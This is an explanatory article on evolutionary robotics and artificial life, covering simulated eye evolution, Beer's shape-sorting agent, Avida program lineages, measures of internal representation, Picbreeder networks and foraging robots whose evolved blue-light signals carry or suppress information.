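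### How Tiwary and colleagues evolved eyes

All these systems began with a complete camera. Biologists had meanwhile modelled how an eye could arise. In 1994, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger of Lund University estimated that a patch of light-sensitive cells could become an image-forming eye within a few hundred thousand years (The New York Times, 2026). Their model covered only the shape of the eye and left out the animal that uses it.

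Nilsson was also part of a team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that evolved eyes in simulated agents that had to use them. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, represented each agent as a sphere that controls its direction and speed. The ancestor has one eye with one photoreceptor, which amounts to a single pixel, and a field of view of 45 degrees. Three groups of genes describe the agent:

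| Genes | What they set | How the experiments used them |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | Number of eyes, how widely they spread around the body, field of view from 1 to 100 degrees | The number and spread of eyes evolved in the first experiment |
| Optical | Number of photoreceptors, size of the pupil, shape of a light-bending element, refractive index from 1 to 2 | Photoreceptors evolved in the first experiment, the other traits in the second |
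| Neural | Number of earlier images in memory, number of neurons (1 to 512) in each of two layers | The researchers varied them in the third experiment |

The eyes lie on the sphere's equator, evenly spaced and symmetrical. For example, three eyes with a spread of 90 degrees point to −45, 0 and 45 degrees. The full encoding allows about 10<sup>20</sup> combinations.

Evolution takes place in an outer loop that uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). Each generation has 16 genotypes. Unlike a basic evolution strategy, CMA-ES records which changes succeed together. If agents do well when they have both more eyes and a wider spread, later samples will tend to increase both. The number of generations ranged from about 50 to at least 130, depending on the experiment.

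An inner loop trains every agent in each generation using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its network so that rewarded actions become more likely. PPO limits how far a single adjustment can change the agent's behaviour. Training lasts up to a million steps, and the agent's average result over six test episodes then becomes its fitness. Fifty generations of 16 agents therefore require up to 800 million training steps.

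In the newer simulation, offspring inherit the design of their eyes but not the weights of their network, so an agent with a mutated eye learns from scratch how to use it. In the gantry robot, a mutation that moved a visual patch left the robot with a network adapted to the old position, so even an improvement could lower the score at first. Learning from scratch means that selection favours eyes that are easy to learn with. This resembles the Baldwin effect, the biological idea that the ability to learn can influence which genes spread. The disadvantages are that training takes computation and that its results depend partly on luck. Tiwary and colleagues allowed the same genotype to appear more than once and trained it from a different random start each time.

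There were three tasks. In *navigation*, the agent had to move through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls, which had black and white stripes of various widths. In *detection*, it had to reach a sphere that represented food and avoid spheres that represented poison. The two kinds of sphere differed only in the angle of a fine pattern on their surface. *Tracking* was the same as detection, except that the spheres moved.

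The fitness function for detection gave 1.5 points for every unit of distance the agent moved closer to the food. Reaching the food earned another 10 points, reaching poison lost 10, and touching a wall lost 2. An agent that started 4 units away and went straight to the food would earn 1.5 × 4 + 10 = 16 points. The food then reappeared elsewhere and the agent continued. The rewards during training followed the same pattern with smaller values. Neither the fitness function nor the training rewards gave points for more eyes, a wider view or a sharper image.

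### Many eyes for navigation, two for detection

The first experiment compared navigation with detection. In the maze, some populations first evolved many eyes with a single photoreceptor each, spread around the body like the units of an insect's compound eye. From about generation 15, many agents had fewer eyes with more photoreceptors in each. By generation 50, most had seven eyes, each with a row of four photoreceptors, and a total field of view of 135 degrees.

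In the detection task, the population converged on two forward-facing eyes, each with a grid of 15 by 15 photoreceptors. The agents lost their side vision but could tell food from poison at a greater distance. They had 450 photoreceptors in total, compared with 28 in the navigating agents. Tiwary and colleagues ran each task five times from different random starts.

The totals make the difference look larger than it is, because the researchers treated the maze as flat and let navigating agents add photoreceptors only in a horizontal row. It is fairer to compare the number of photoreceptors across the eye, which was four in the navigating agents and fifteen in the detecting ones. If each eye kept its original 45-degree view, each photoreceptor covered about 11 degrees in the navigating agents and 3 degrees in the detecting ones.

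The seven-eyed design was more surprising than the two-eyed one. A typical compound eye has many units that each contribute one pixel to the image. Each of the evolved eyes instead formed its own small image, like the "eyelets" of Strepsiptera, a group of parasitic insects. Tiwary and colleagues say that they did not design the system to produce eyelets, and that eyelets scored better in the maze than single-pixel eyes. They think eyelets probably did better because the simulation left out some advantages of compound eyes, so they do not conclude that eyelets are generally better. The missing advantages include combining signals from neighbouring units, comparing colours, and packing the units closely together.

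### The appearance of lenses

The second experiment kept the two forward-facing eyes from the detection task and let their optics evolve. At first only the pupil could change. A wide pupil admits plenty of light but gives a blurred image, while a narrow one gives a sharper but darker image. The simulation calculates what the agent sees as

image = (scene blurred by the eye) × *r*² + noise

where *r* is the radius of the pupil. Halving the radius leaves a quarter of the light, but the noise stays the same, so details become harder to distinguish from random variation.

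Over 30 generations the pupils shrank from fully open to almost a pinhole, and then the scores stopped rising. The agents still found food only occasionally, by chance.

The researchers then also let mutation change the shape of a transparent element in front of the retina, described by a 4 by 4 grid of numbers, and its refractive index, which determines how strongly it bends light. Performance fell at first because random shapes scattered the light. Between generations 30 and 50 the element became slightly convex, and it then developed into a lens that focused light. The pupils widened again, since the agents no longer needed a small opening for a sharp image. By generation 130 the agents found food reliably, and the best ones found it several times in an episode.

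The unsuccessful agents had uneven elements with several peaks, which spread the light from one point over a wide area. The best agents had elements with a single smooth peak. Fitness depended only on reaching the right spheres, and agents that could see the pattern on a sphere made better choices, so lenses became common.

### Visual acuity and network size

In the third experiment, Tiwary and colleagues themselves varied the sharpness of the eyes, the size of the network and the length of its memory to see how each affected performance. They measured sharpness in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of dark and light stripes that an eye can distinguish within one degree of its view. An eye needs at least two photoreceptors to distinguish a pair, so one with 15 photoreceptors across 45 degrees can distinguish one pair every 6 degrees, or about 0.17 cycles per degree.

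Larger networks performed better, but only if the eyes also became sharper. The team fitted a power law, *L* = *c* × *N*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network. The exponent *k* was 0.69 for navigation, 0.74 for detection and 0.59 for tracking. The article refers to error in some places and performance in others, but because the exponents are positive, *L* makes sense only as performance. On that reading, doubling *N* improves performance by about 61% for navigation, 67% for detection and 51% for tracking, as long as the eyes supply enough detail.

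With blurred eyes, enlarging the network could not raise performance above a certain level. Sharpening the eyes without enlarging the network also brought little further benefit. Detection required a higher minimum acuity than the other two tasks. A longer memory could partly make up for a smaller network, especially in tracking, where several successive images show how an object is moving.

The exponents are less certain than the general pattern. In a January 2025 preprint, Tiwary and colleagues reported exponents of 0.85 for both navigation and detection and 0.43 for tracking.

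The experiment measured which combinations of eye and network work well, but it did not show eyes and brains evolving together, because selection did not choose the combinations. Brian Cheung, one of the senior researchers, says in MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* (2025) that beyond some point a bigger brain does not help the agents and that in nature it would waste resources. The simulation supports the first claim but does not test the second, because its fitness function did not penalize additional neurons, whereas an animal has to supply its brain with energy.

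### How much the researchers built in

Tiwary and colleagues say on their project website that they want visual intelligence to emerge rather than come from fixed datasets and human biases. Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* goes further and says the digital creatures received no instructions. In it, Nilsson says the artificial evolution "produces the same results as in real life".

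The researchers did not specify which eye the agents should evolve, but they supplied many of the components. According to MIT, the team turned the elements of a camera, including sensors, lenses and apertures, into adjustable values. Cheung says that it was hard to decide which ingredients the simulation needed. A single mutation could add a complete, working eye, already connected to its own small processing network. Cliff and colleagues had warned about this kind of ready-made unit in 1993 because it makes some evolutionary paths much easier than others.

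The encoding also excluded the eyes of some familiar animals. All of an agent's eyes had the same number of photoreceptors, so a navigating agent could not evolve two sharp eyes at the front and several weaker ones at the sides. The genes also could not describe the compound eyes of dragonflies, which have areas of higher resolution.

The allowed mutations mattered most in the lens experiment. Tiwary and colleagues supplied a transparent element that could bend light and decided when its shape could begin to change. They also wrote the trade-off between sharpness and brightness into the equation for the image. Evolution produced the convex shape, which was selected from many useless ones only by the agents' success at finding food. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a lens is useful once a pinhole eye has reached its limit, but it is little evidence of how living tissue first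 came to bend light. One hypothesis is that the fluid inside the eye gradually became denser, a process the researchers deliberately left out.

Each task also favoured a particular kind of eye. An eye with too few photoreceptors cannot see the angle of a fine pattern, so agents could succeed at detection only if they evolved sharp vision. The comparison between the tasks is more informative, because both populations had the same ancestor and nearly the same possible mutations, yet their eyes developed in opposite directions. The task must explain most of that difference, although the rule about horizontal rows contributed to it. The preprint by Tiwary and colleagues reports a similar split, but there the navigating agents had a total view of 270 degrees instead of 135, and their ancestor started with a wider eye. The contrast between wide and sharp vision therefore seems more dependable than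 any particular number of eyes or degrees.

The claim about real life also needs qualifying. Nilsson says that scattered photoreceptors, compound eyes and camera-type eyes all appeared in the simulation. The published article reports arrangements like compound eyes only in early generations, and says the final navigating agents resembled Strepsiptera more than typical insects. Tiwary and colleagues are more cautious than the press material, describing their results as showing plausible causal links. They acknowledge that animals have to solve many visual tasks at once, and suggest that future work combine tasks and add predators and prey.

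The evolutionary biologist Lauren Sumner-Rooney, who did not take part in the study, welcomed it. She told O'Grady, in *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*, that earlier models had simulated vision separately from other abilities, and that including how an agent learns about its world comes much closer to how biology works.

The simulation leaves out how bodies grow, which may have influenced the eyes of chitons, molluscs that carry eyes in their shell plates. According to Nautilus' *These Eyes Shine on the Path of Evolution*, the number of slits in a chiton's shell determined which type of visual system its lineage evolved. Sumner-Rooney suggested that the reason might be the way the plates grow, not what the animal needs to see. Chitons add eyes at the edge of the shell throughout their lives, and an individual might start with 10 and end with 200. The simulated agents' genes specify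 the finished eyes directly, so those eyes can reflect the demands of the task and the limits that the researchers set, but not how a body develops. A high score also does not establish that an agent perceives its surroundings accurately, since it needs only enough information to choose the right action.

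## How researchers explain an evolved agent, 1996 to the present

An evolved agent's score measures how well the agent does its task, but not how it does it. To find that out, researchers have to examine the agent itself, as Thompson did when he disabled cells on his chip, and as Floreano and Mondada did when they recorded neuron activity in a Khepera robot. Later researchers made this work more systematic by analysing agents with dynamical systems theory, editing the code of evolved programs, measuring the information that agents store, and comparing evolved networks with others that behave identically. Researchers still disagree about whether anything in some of these agents should count as a representation of the world.

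### Beer's circle-catching agent

In 1996 Randall Beer of Case Western Reserve University evolved simulated agents that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), he tried to explain everything the best agent did.

The agent is a disc 30 units wide that moves left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. Seven rays fan out above it across 30 degrees. When a ray meets an object, it excites one sensory neuron, more strongly the closer the object is. The objects are circles 30 units wide and diamonds with sides of 30 units. The diamonds stand on a corner, so they are about 42 units wide. A circle fits exactly inside a diamond, so the two shapes differ only at the diamond's corners.

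The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also connect to each other and drive two motor neurons. Every neuron follows the same equation:

τ<sub>*i*</sub> × (rate of change of *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) = −*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> σ(*g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*<sub>*j*</sub> + θ<sub>*j*</sub>)) + *I*<sub>*i*</sub>

- *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the state of neuron *i*, and −*s*<sub>*i*</sub> makes it fade towards zero when nothing excites the neuron.
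- *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the weight of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. The sum adds up the signals from all the neurons that feed neuron *i*.
- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) converts a state into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θ sets how easily a neuron becomes active, and the gain *g* sets how sharply.
- *I*<sub>*i*</sub> is the signal from a ray, which only sensory neurons receive.
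- τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the time constant, which sets how slowly the neuron reacts. If its input jumps to a new constant value, a neuron with no connection to itself covers about 63% of the distance to its new state in a time of τ.

The motor neurons push in opposite directions, and the agent's speed is five times the difference between their outputs. Because the neurons react slowly, the agent's movement depends on what it sensed a moment ago as well as what it senses now.

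The genetic algorithm set the weights, biases, time constants and gain. Each agent faced 24 falling objects. It scored 1 − *d* for a circle and *d* for a diamond, where *d* is the horizontal distance between the centres of the agent and the object, scaled from 0 to 1, when the object reaches the agent's height. The best agent scored 99.83% on these trials and 97.08% on 10,000 others with random starting positions.

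The score did not specify how to tell the shapes apart. The agent first moves under the object, then sweeps from side to side beneath it. Under a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops in the middle. Under a diamond, the agent pauses on the second turn back, then moves further away. Its seven rays give a very coarse picture, and Beer thought the sweeps probably made the small differences between the shapes easier to detect.

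To find out which differences mattered, he showed the agent circles with some of the diamond's corners attached. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at it made almost no difference. He then tried lines, wedges, ellipses and other shapes. For all of them, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33 units, so it was mainly responding to width.

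Beer also tested when the agent made its decision. He replaced a circle with a diamond partway through the fall, and if the agent still caught it, he took the agent to be already committed to catching. He also did the reverse. The effect of a switch appeared and disappeared several times during a fall, whereas if the agent had decided at one moment, early switches would have changed the outcome and late ones would not. With circles, the agent was mostly committed during its first sweep, uncommitted during later ones, and committed again at each turn. The result became stable only when the catch or escape was nearly complete. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent decides first and then acts.

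### How Beer separated agent, body and environment

An object's position in the agent's view affects how the agent moves, which in turn changes that position. To separate these two effects, Beer held an object still at each point in the field of view and calculated the speed the agent would eventually reach. This gave a map for each shape, with regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away, and a central region where it stops.

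He then drew the real trajectories over the maps. The agent moves towards the object, but its neurons respond late, so it passes the middle. On the other side it turns back, as the map shows, and overshoots again, which explains the sweeps. Under a circle, the agent eventually enters the stopping region slowly enough to stay there. A diamond is wider and touches the outer rays sooner, so its avoidance regions are larger and begin higher up. They push the agent away before it can settle.

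Finally, Beer traced the maps to individual neurons. In the last sweep under a circle, one interneuron normally switches off another that is still driving the agent sideways. He predicted that cutting this connection at that moment would make the agent overshoot the circle. It did, and the agent then avoided the circle.

The analysis also explained a strange result from Beer's tests with shapes halfway between a circle and a diamond, which the agent had never met during evolution. The agent avoided most of the wider ones but caught many that were about 40 units wide. According to his maps, the agent crosses the middle several times as an object falls, and catches the object if one of the crossings coincides with the stopping region. With a circle, this happens at the fourth crossing. Widening the object moves the region upwards until it coincides with the third crossing, which produces the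 unexpected catches. Still wider objects should therefore produce two more groups of catches, at the second and first crossings. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both groups, one at widths of about 48 to 54 and the other from about 59.

### Reading and editing an Avida program

Beer needed maps because it is hard to infer behaviour from a list of weights. A program in Avida is easier to inspect. It consists of instructions from a set of 26, and a researcher can record exactly which ones run, in what order and how often (Fortuna, 2022, *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*).

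Laura Grabowski and colleagues used this advantage in a 2013 study of Avida programs that followed trails of nutrients. The programs did better if they used past experience to choose their next move. In one population, they evolved a way to count their own steps, although counting was only indirectly related to fitness. Watching a program move the right distance does not reveal whether it is counting or responding to its surroundings. The team could identify the counter by following the program's instructions, and could see how it had developed by examining the program's ancestors.

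Richard Lenski and colleagues had examined ancestors in the same way in 2003, when they studied how a complicated logical operation called EQU evolves. EQU compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's only built-in logical instruction is NAND, which gives a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program needs at least five NAND operations to perform EQU, and it must also move the intermediate results to the right places.

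EQU evolved only where simpler operations also earned processor time. The simpler operations therefore helped to produce EQU, but selection favoured them for the time they earned immediately, since it cannot favour a step for what it might lead to later.

To see what those steps were, the researchers traced the first program that performed EQU back to the ancestor they had written. Each Avida program has one parent, so the lineage was a single line. In the population they studied most closely, the line had 111 steps. Of these, 45 raised fitness relative to the parent program, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it.

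One of the harmful mutations came immediately before EQU appeared and cut the program's fitness by about half. To test whether EQU depended on this mutation or the lineage had merely survived it, the researchers reversed it in the program that performed EQU, and the program lost the ability. The mutation that produced EQU therefore depended on the harmful one before it. Someone looking only at the finished program would see a useful instruction and might wrongly assume that it had always been useful.

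The team also used knockouts, in which a researcher disables one part of an agent to see which ability it loses. They replaced the instructions of the first EQU program one at a time with an instruction that does nothing. Thirty-five of the program's 60 instructions were necessary for EQU.

A knockout clearly shows a part's effect only under the conditions tested. Fortuna describes a 100-instruction program that performs one logical operation with one set of input numbers and a different operation with another set, running more than twice as many instructions in the second case. An instruction that seems useless in one test may therefore matter in another. Knockouts can also miss parts that back each other up, because disabling either one alone may have no effect.

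A complete description of an evolved controller may not explain it. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, reduced one controller to eight logical rules that describe it exactly. The rules are enough to predict what every part will do next, but not to work out what any part is for. One rule, for example, combines five different conditions.

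### A measure of what an agent remembers

Marstaller and colleagues wanted to know how much such a controller represents its surroundings, even if no one can follow its logic. They used a task similar to Beer's but made memory necessary. Blocks fall diagonally, to the left or right, through a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent has to catch those two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide. It has four sensors, with a gap in the middle, and each registers only whether a block is above it. Most readings could come from either size of block, and no single reading reveals the direction, so the agent has to compare readings from different moments.

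The team defined representation as the information that an agent's internal state carries about the world beyond what its sensors currently supply:

*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*)

*E* is the state of the environment, *M* the internal state of the agent, including its motor outputs, and *S* the state of its sensors. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The colon means "shared between" and the vertical bar means "given". The same quantity can take a form that is easier to read:

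*R* = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*)

The first term is the uncertainty about the environment for someone who knows only the sensor readings. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the internal state.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the current sensor reading is the same either way. The first term is then 1 bit. If one part of the controller always records the direction correctly, the second term is 0 and *R* is 1 bit. If that part is right three times out of four, about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so *R* is about 0.19 bits. If it copies a sensor, it adds no information and *R* is 0. A digital camera also has an *R* of 0, because its sensor determines everything it stores.

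The researchers computed *R* separately for four facts: whether the sensors detected anything, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving. They could also compute *R* for individual parts of the controller and for earlier moments. *R* can therefore show which facts an agent stores, roughly where it stores them and how far back in time they go. Behaviour does not reveal this directly, since a correct catch looks the same wherever the agent stores the information.

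They evolved two types of controller in 200 runs of 10,000 generations each. One was an ordinary neural network with connections that could evolve. The other, which they call a Markov brain, consisted of logic gates connecting parts that are either on or off. Both types had four sensors, two motor outputs and ten internal parts. In both, average fitness and average *R* rose over the generations. The internal states carried more information about the situation two steps earlier than about the present, which fits the task, because detecting movement requires at least two readings. Some parts mostly stored one fact, but the information was usually spread over several.

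Among the Markov brains, a higher *R* tended to go with higher fitness (a correlation of 0.55), and eighteen of them performed perfectly. The best neural network got 77 of 80 trials right, but *R* and fitness were not significantly correlated among the neural networks, so a high *R* is not a general sign of a good agent. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks form memories less easily.

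The measure could also miss information about anything other than the four facts, which the researchers chose themselves. It also counts information that an agent stores but never uses. To find out whether stored information affects behaviour, a researcher has to change it, for example with a knockout.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

If two systems behave identically in every possible situation, only their internal structure can distinguish them. Researchers can rarely check for identical behavior, because no one can try every input to a large network. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images, provided networks small enough to test on every input.

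Each Picbreeder network draws one image. It takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour of that point. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the website mutated the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Networks started small and grew as mutations added units and connections. Visitors had no fixed target and followed whatever interested them, and one line of images led to a skull.

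In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) arranged the skull network in layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout but random weights and trained it to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The two networks produced images that looked the same.

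The input is just a position, so the output of every internal unit also forms an image. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of these images match from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the images form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves do not match until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and watched how the image of the skull changed. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while in the trained network, changing a weight distorted the whole image. They call the evolved network's structure unified and factored, because it stores each regularity once and keeps different features separate. They call the trained network's structure fractured and entangled.

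The researchers illustrated typical examples that showed each network at its best, and they published the full set so that others could check their selection. They also tested whether the trained network contained orderly features spread across many units, which would not be visible in any single unit. They looked at combinations of units and changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved one still produced sensible variations.

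The comparison does not show that evolution in general produces tidy networks, because the evolved skull also differed from the trained copy in having human breeders, a network that grew gradually and no target. In an earlier experiment, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley separated some of these factors by running Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human breeders. The resulting networks needed many more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore think that the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

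Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether this difference in structure has consequences. They repeatedly retrained both kinds of network on one part of an image, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and then measured the damage to the part left out of the training. The evolved networks lost substantially less. However, the variations suited the evolved networks' structure, and Lehman and Stanley expect unsuitable or very large changes to damage those networks too.

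They also trained new networks to reproduce the orderly internal patterns, and these networks forgot less as well. This supports the idea that the structure itself reduces forgetting, even when it did not evolve. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a related attempt to encourage such patterns during ordinary training by adding a term to the training score that favours the regularity found in Picbreeder networks.

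### The dispute over internal representations

Kumar and colleagues say the evolved skull network represents symmetry. An older question is whether an agent that acts in a world also needs representations. Cognitive scientists traditionally explained intelligent behaviour by saying that the agent works with internal representations, which stand in for objects outside it. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do without representations.

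Beer uses his own agent to argue against representations. He looked for anything inside it that stood for a circle, a corner or a width, and found nothing, even though width determines what the agent does. The same interneurons are active several times during a fall, whether the object is a circle or a diamond. The effect of their activity depends on the object's position and the state of the other neurons. The distinction between circles and diamonds arises only as the body moves under a falling object, so the network alone does not distinguish them. If the object stops falling, the agent makes a stereotyped movement that depends on the object's height.

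He also rejects the argument that an agent must have representations if it does more than react to its current input. Any system with an internal state that changes slowly enough can respond differently to the same input, depending on past events. He argues that if every internal state that correlates with the world counts as a representation, no experiment could refute the claim that minds work by representation. He does not accept knockouts as proof of representation either, because they show that a part affects behaviour but not that it stands for something.

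Marstaller and colleagues answer part of this with their definition of *R*, which excludes internal states that carry no information about the environment or merely repeat the sensors. *R* can detect information spread over many parts, which a search for circle detectors or corner detectors would miss. They consider it an important feature of representation that an internal state, like a memory, can be wrong about the world. They argue that robots without representations succeed only at tasks that require no knowledge of the past or of the wider context. Their own task requires memory, and as the agents improved, their memory of the relevant facts increased.

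Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. The object in Beer's task usually stays in view, and he accepts that critics may find the task too simple to require representations. An agent that has to remember a block has more reason to store facts about it. But the definition of representation matters more than the tasks. Beer could accept a high *R* and still say that it measures only a correlation between internal states and the world, after subtracting what the sensors supply. He wants an identifiable internal state that stands for something and that the agent uses as a substitute for it.

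Researchers could bring the two sides closer by changing only the part that seems to record a block's direction and checking whether the agent then moves as if the block were travelling the other way. That would be better evidence of a substitute than general failure after a knockout. The test would be harder when the information is spread over several parts, as it usually was in the Markov brains.

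Some evolved agents store information about things they cannot currently sense, and the Khepera neuron that tracked both battery and position may be another example. Beer's agent shows that a controller can sort objects reliably without any part that corresponds to the categories an observer would use.

### Mistakes in interpreting evolved traits

All these methods start from a finished agent, and researchers can easily invent a plausible reason for any trait of a successful agent. They may wrongly assume that selection favoured every trait. The fin on Krcah's swimming creature had no use, and the opening letters in Axelrod's strategies became fixed at arbitrary values. A knockout can show whether a trait contributes anything, but not why it spread.

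Researchers can test an explanation of that kind by running evolution again without the supposed cause. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes an example in which Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an artificial retina of eight pixels. Selection for performance alone did not lead to modules, although the task divides naturally into two halves. Networks with a separate module for each half appeared when the researchers also favoured fewer connections. An observer who saw only these networks might think that the task had produced the modules. The networks also adapted faster to new environments, which could easily have been mistaken for the reason the modules evolved.

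A trait might also arise without selection. To see how much representation appears by chance, Marstaller and colleagues measured *R* in 100,000 random controllers of each type before looking at the evolved ones.

Hindsight bias is harder to remove because a report written after the run relies on memory, even if, as Lehman and colleagues think, experimenters can generally report honestly on their own surprise. Recording the expected solution before the run is safer, as the Brandeis team effectively did when they built Braitenberg's design as an upper bound. The explanation should also lead to a prediction about something no one has yet observed. Beer tested his account of the sweeps this way with wider diamonds, and it could easily have failed.

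Another mistake is to treat one run as typical. Beer analysed the best agent from 14 runs, only seven of which produced an agent that scored above 90%. He says no one had yet established whether other agents solved the task in the same way. He and his colleagues had already compared a large set of successful evolved walking controllers to see what they had in common. Without such a comparison, an analysis can show that a mechanism is possible but not that it is typical. The step counter evolved in only one population.

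The remedy is to repeat the run from different random starts, analyse several of the successful agents and report how many have the trait. Repeating it with another kind of controller can matter just as much. If Marstaller and colleagues had used only Markov brains, their 200 runs would have suggested that agents with more representation generally perform better. Their results with neural networks contradicted this.

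## Signals and deception among evolved robots, 2007 to 2011

Researchers can agree on how an evolved trait works and still disagree about what to call it. In Lausanne, Dario Floreano, the biologist Laurent Keller and the doctoral student Sara Mitri evolved groups of robots that could switch a blue light on and off. The score rewarded only finding food and avoiding poison. The light came to guide other robots to the food in only some groups. The team first described the robots in the remaining groups as deceptive, but Mitri later concluded that they were only concealing information.

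### Foraging robots with a blue light

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed ten robots in a 3-by-3-metre arena with food and poison near opposite corners. Both gave off red light that the robots could see from anywhere, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison.

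Each robot had a ring around its body that could shine blue, and a camera that detected red and blue light from all directions. Its neural network connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for the light. The light came on whenever its output rose above zero. The genotype was the list of the network's 30 weights, or 33 in the later experiments, which added an input with a constant value.

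A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gained a point for every step it spent on the food disc and lost one for every step on the poison disc. Using its light did not directly change its score, but a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its own place, because only eight of the ten robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away.

The population consisted of 100 such groups, which evolved for 500 generations in a physics simulator. The team then loaded evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved as the simulated robots had.

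Floreano and colleagues varied two conditions. The ten robots in each group were either clones or unrelated, and the parents of the next generation were either the best 200 individuals in the population or all the robots from the best 20 groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with control populations whose lights did not work.

| Robots in a group | Parents | Where the robots used the light | Time lit at the poison, in runs that signalled poison | Score compared with no lights |
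|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | At the food in 12 runs, at the poison in 8 | 82.3% | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | At the food or at the poison | 18.3% | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best groups | At the food or at the poison | 24.0% | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Mostly away from the food | – | Lower |

Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reports the three gains as between 7% and 17% and the loss as 4.7%.

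Among clones from the best groups, blue light had opposite meanings in different runs. In runs where robots lit up at the food, the others approached blue light. In seven of the eight runs where robots lit up at the poison, the others avoided blue light. Both systems gave the other robots useful information, but signalling at the food led to scores about 30% higher. The researchers think this is because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when feeding robots block the food's red light.

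None of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that started lighting up at the food would have driven away companions that had evolved to avoid blue. The poorer system therefore persisted, much as reciprocity did in most of Axelrod's populations. A few of the populations in which robots signalled the poison only weakly did switch.

The two conditions determine who benefits from a signal. A clone that loses its place at the food loses it to a robot with the same genotype, so the genotype loses little. When the researchers breed from whole groups, they keep or discard all ten robots together, so each robot gains from its neighbours' success. An unrelated robot that competes as an individual helps its rivals overtake it when it guides them to the food.

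Unrelated robots under individual selection used their lights mostly away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs robots still tended to approach blue light. This puzzled the team, because avoiding the light would seem to make more sense.

### How crowding gives away the food

In the first generations, the robots' weights are random, and each robot's light is on about half the time, wherever the robot is. Then the robots become better at finding food and staying there. If six of the ten are at the food, four are scattered around the arena, and each light is still on half the time, an average of three lights shine at the food and two elsewhere. A robot that drives towards the most blue light will therefore often find food, even though no robot has evolved to signal where it is.

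In biology, a cue is information that an animal gives off incidentally, while a signal evolved because of its effect on others, whose response has evolved too. According to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, the main obstacle to communication evolving is that a signal and a suitable response have to arise together, since either may be useless or harmful alone. In Lausanne, crowding made the light a cue before any robot had evolved to use it as a signal, so a response could evolve first.

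Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this by forcing the lights to switch on at random, with a probability of one half at every step. From the third generation, blue light was more intense near the food than in the rest of the arena. After the ninth generation, robots were reliably attracted to the blue light.

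To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, until the robot reached the food. From these four proportions they calculated the entropy *H*, the measure of uncertainty that Marstaller and colleagues also used, and converted it into an index:

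*I* = (*H*<sub>max</sub> − *H*) / *H*<sub>max</sub>

*H*<sub>max</sub> is the entropy when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, in which case *I* is 0. If the food is always in the brightest quarter, *I* is 1. If it is in that quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%, *I* is 0.12.

### Why selection dims the light but does not put it out

In the main experiment, the network again controlled the light. As the robots evolved to gather at the food, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16. More robots now followed the light and crowded the food, so robots that shone there lost feeding time, and those that stayed dark left more offspring. Light use fell, most steeply near the food, and the index dropped sharply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to shine at the food than at the poison.

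The information carried by the lights then levelled off above zero. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the way signalling and the response to it depend on each other. If every robot that sees a light approaches it, a robot that shines near the food draws competitors and does worse. Once the lights carry little information, robots gain little by following them, and the attraction weakens. A robot that shines near the food then draws few competitors and loses almost nothing, so selection hardly acts against it. Mutation keeps producing such robots. If they become common, the lights become informative again, attraction increases, and shining near the food is once more a disadvantage.

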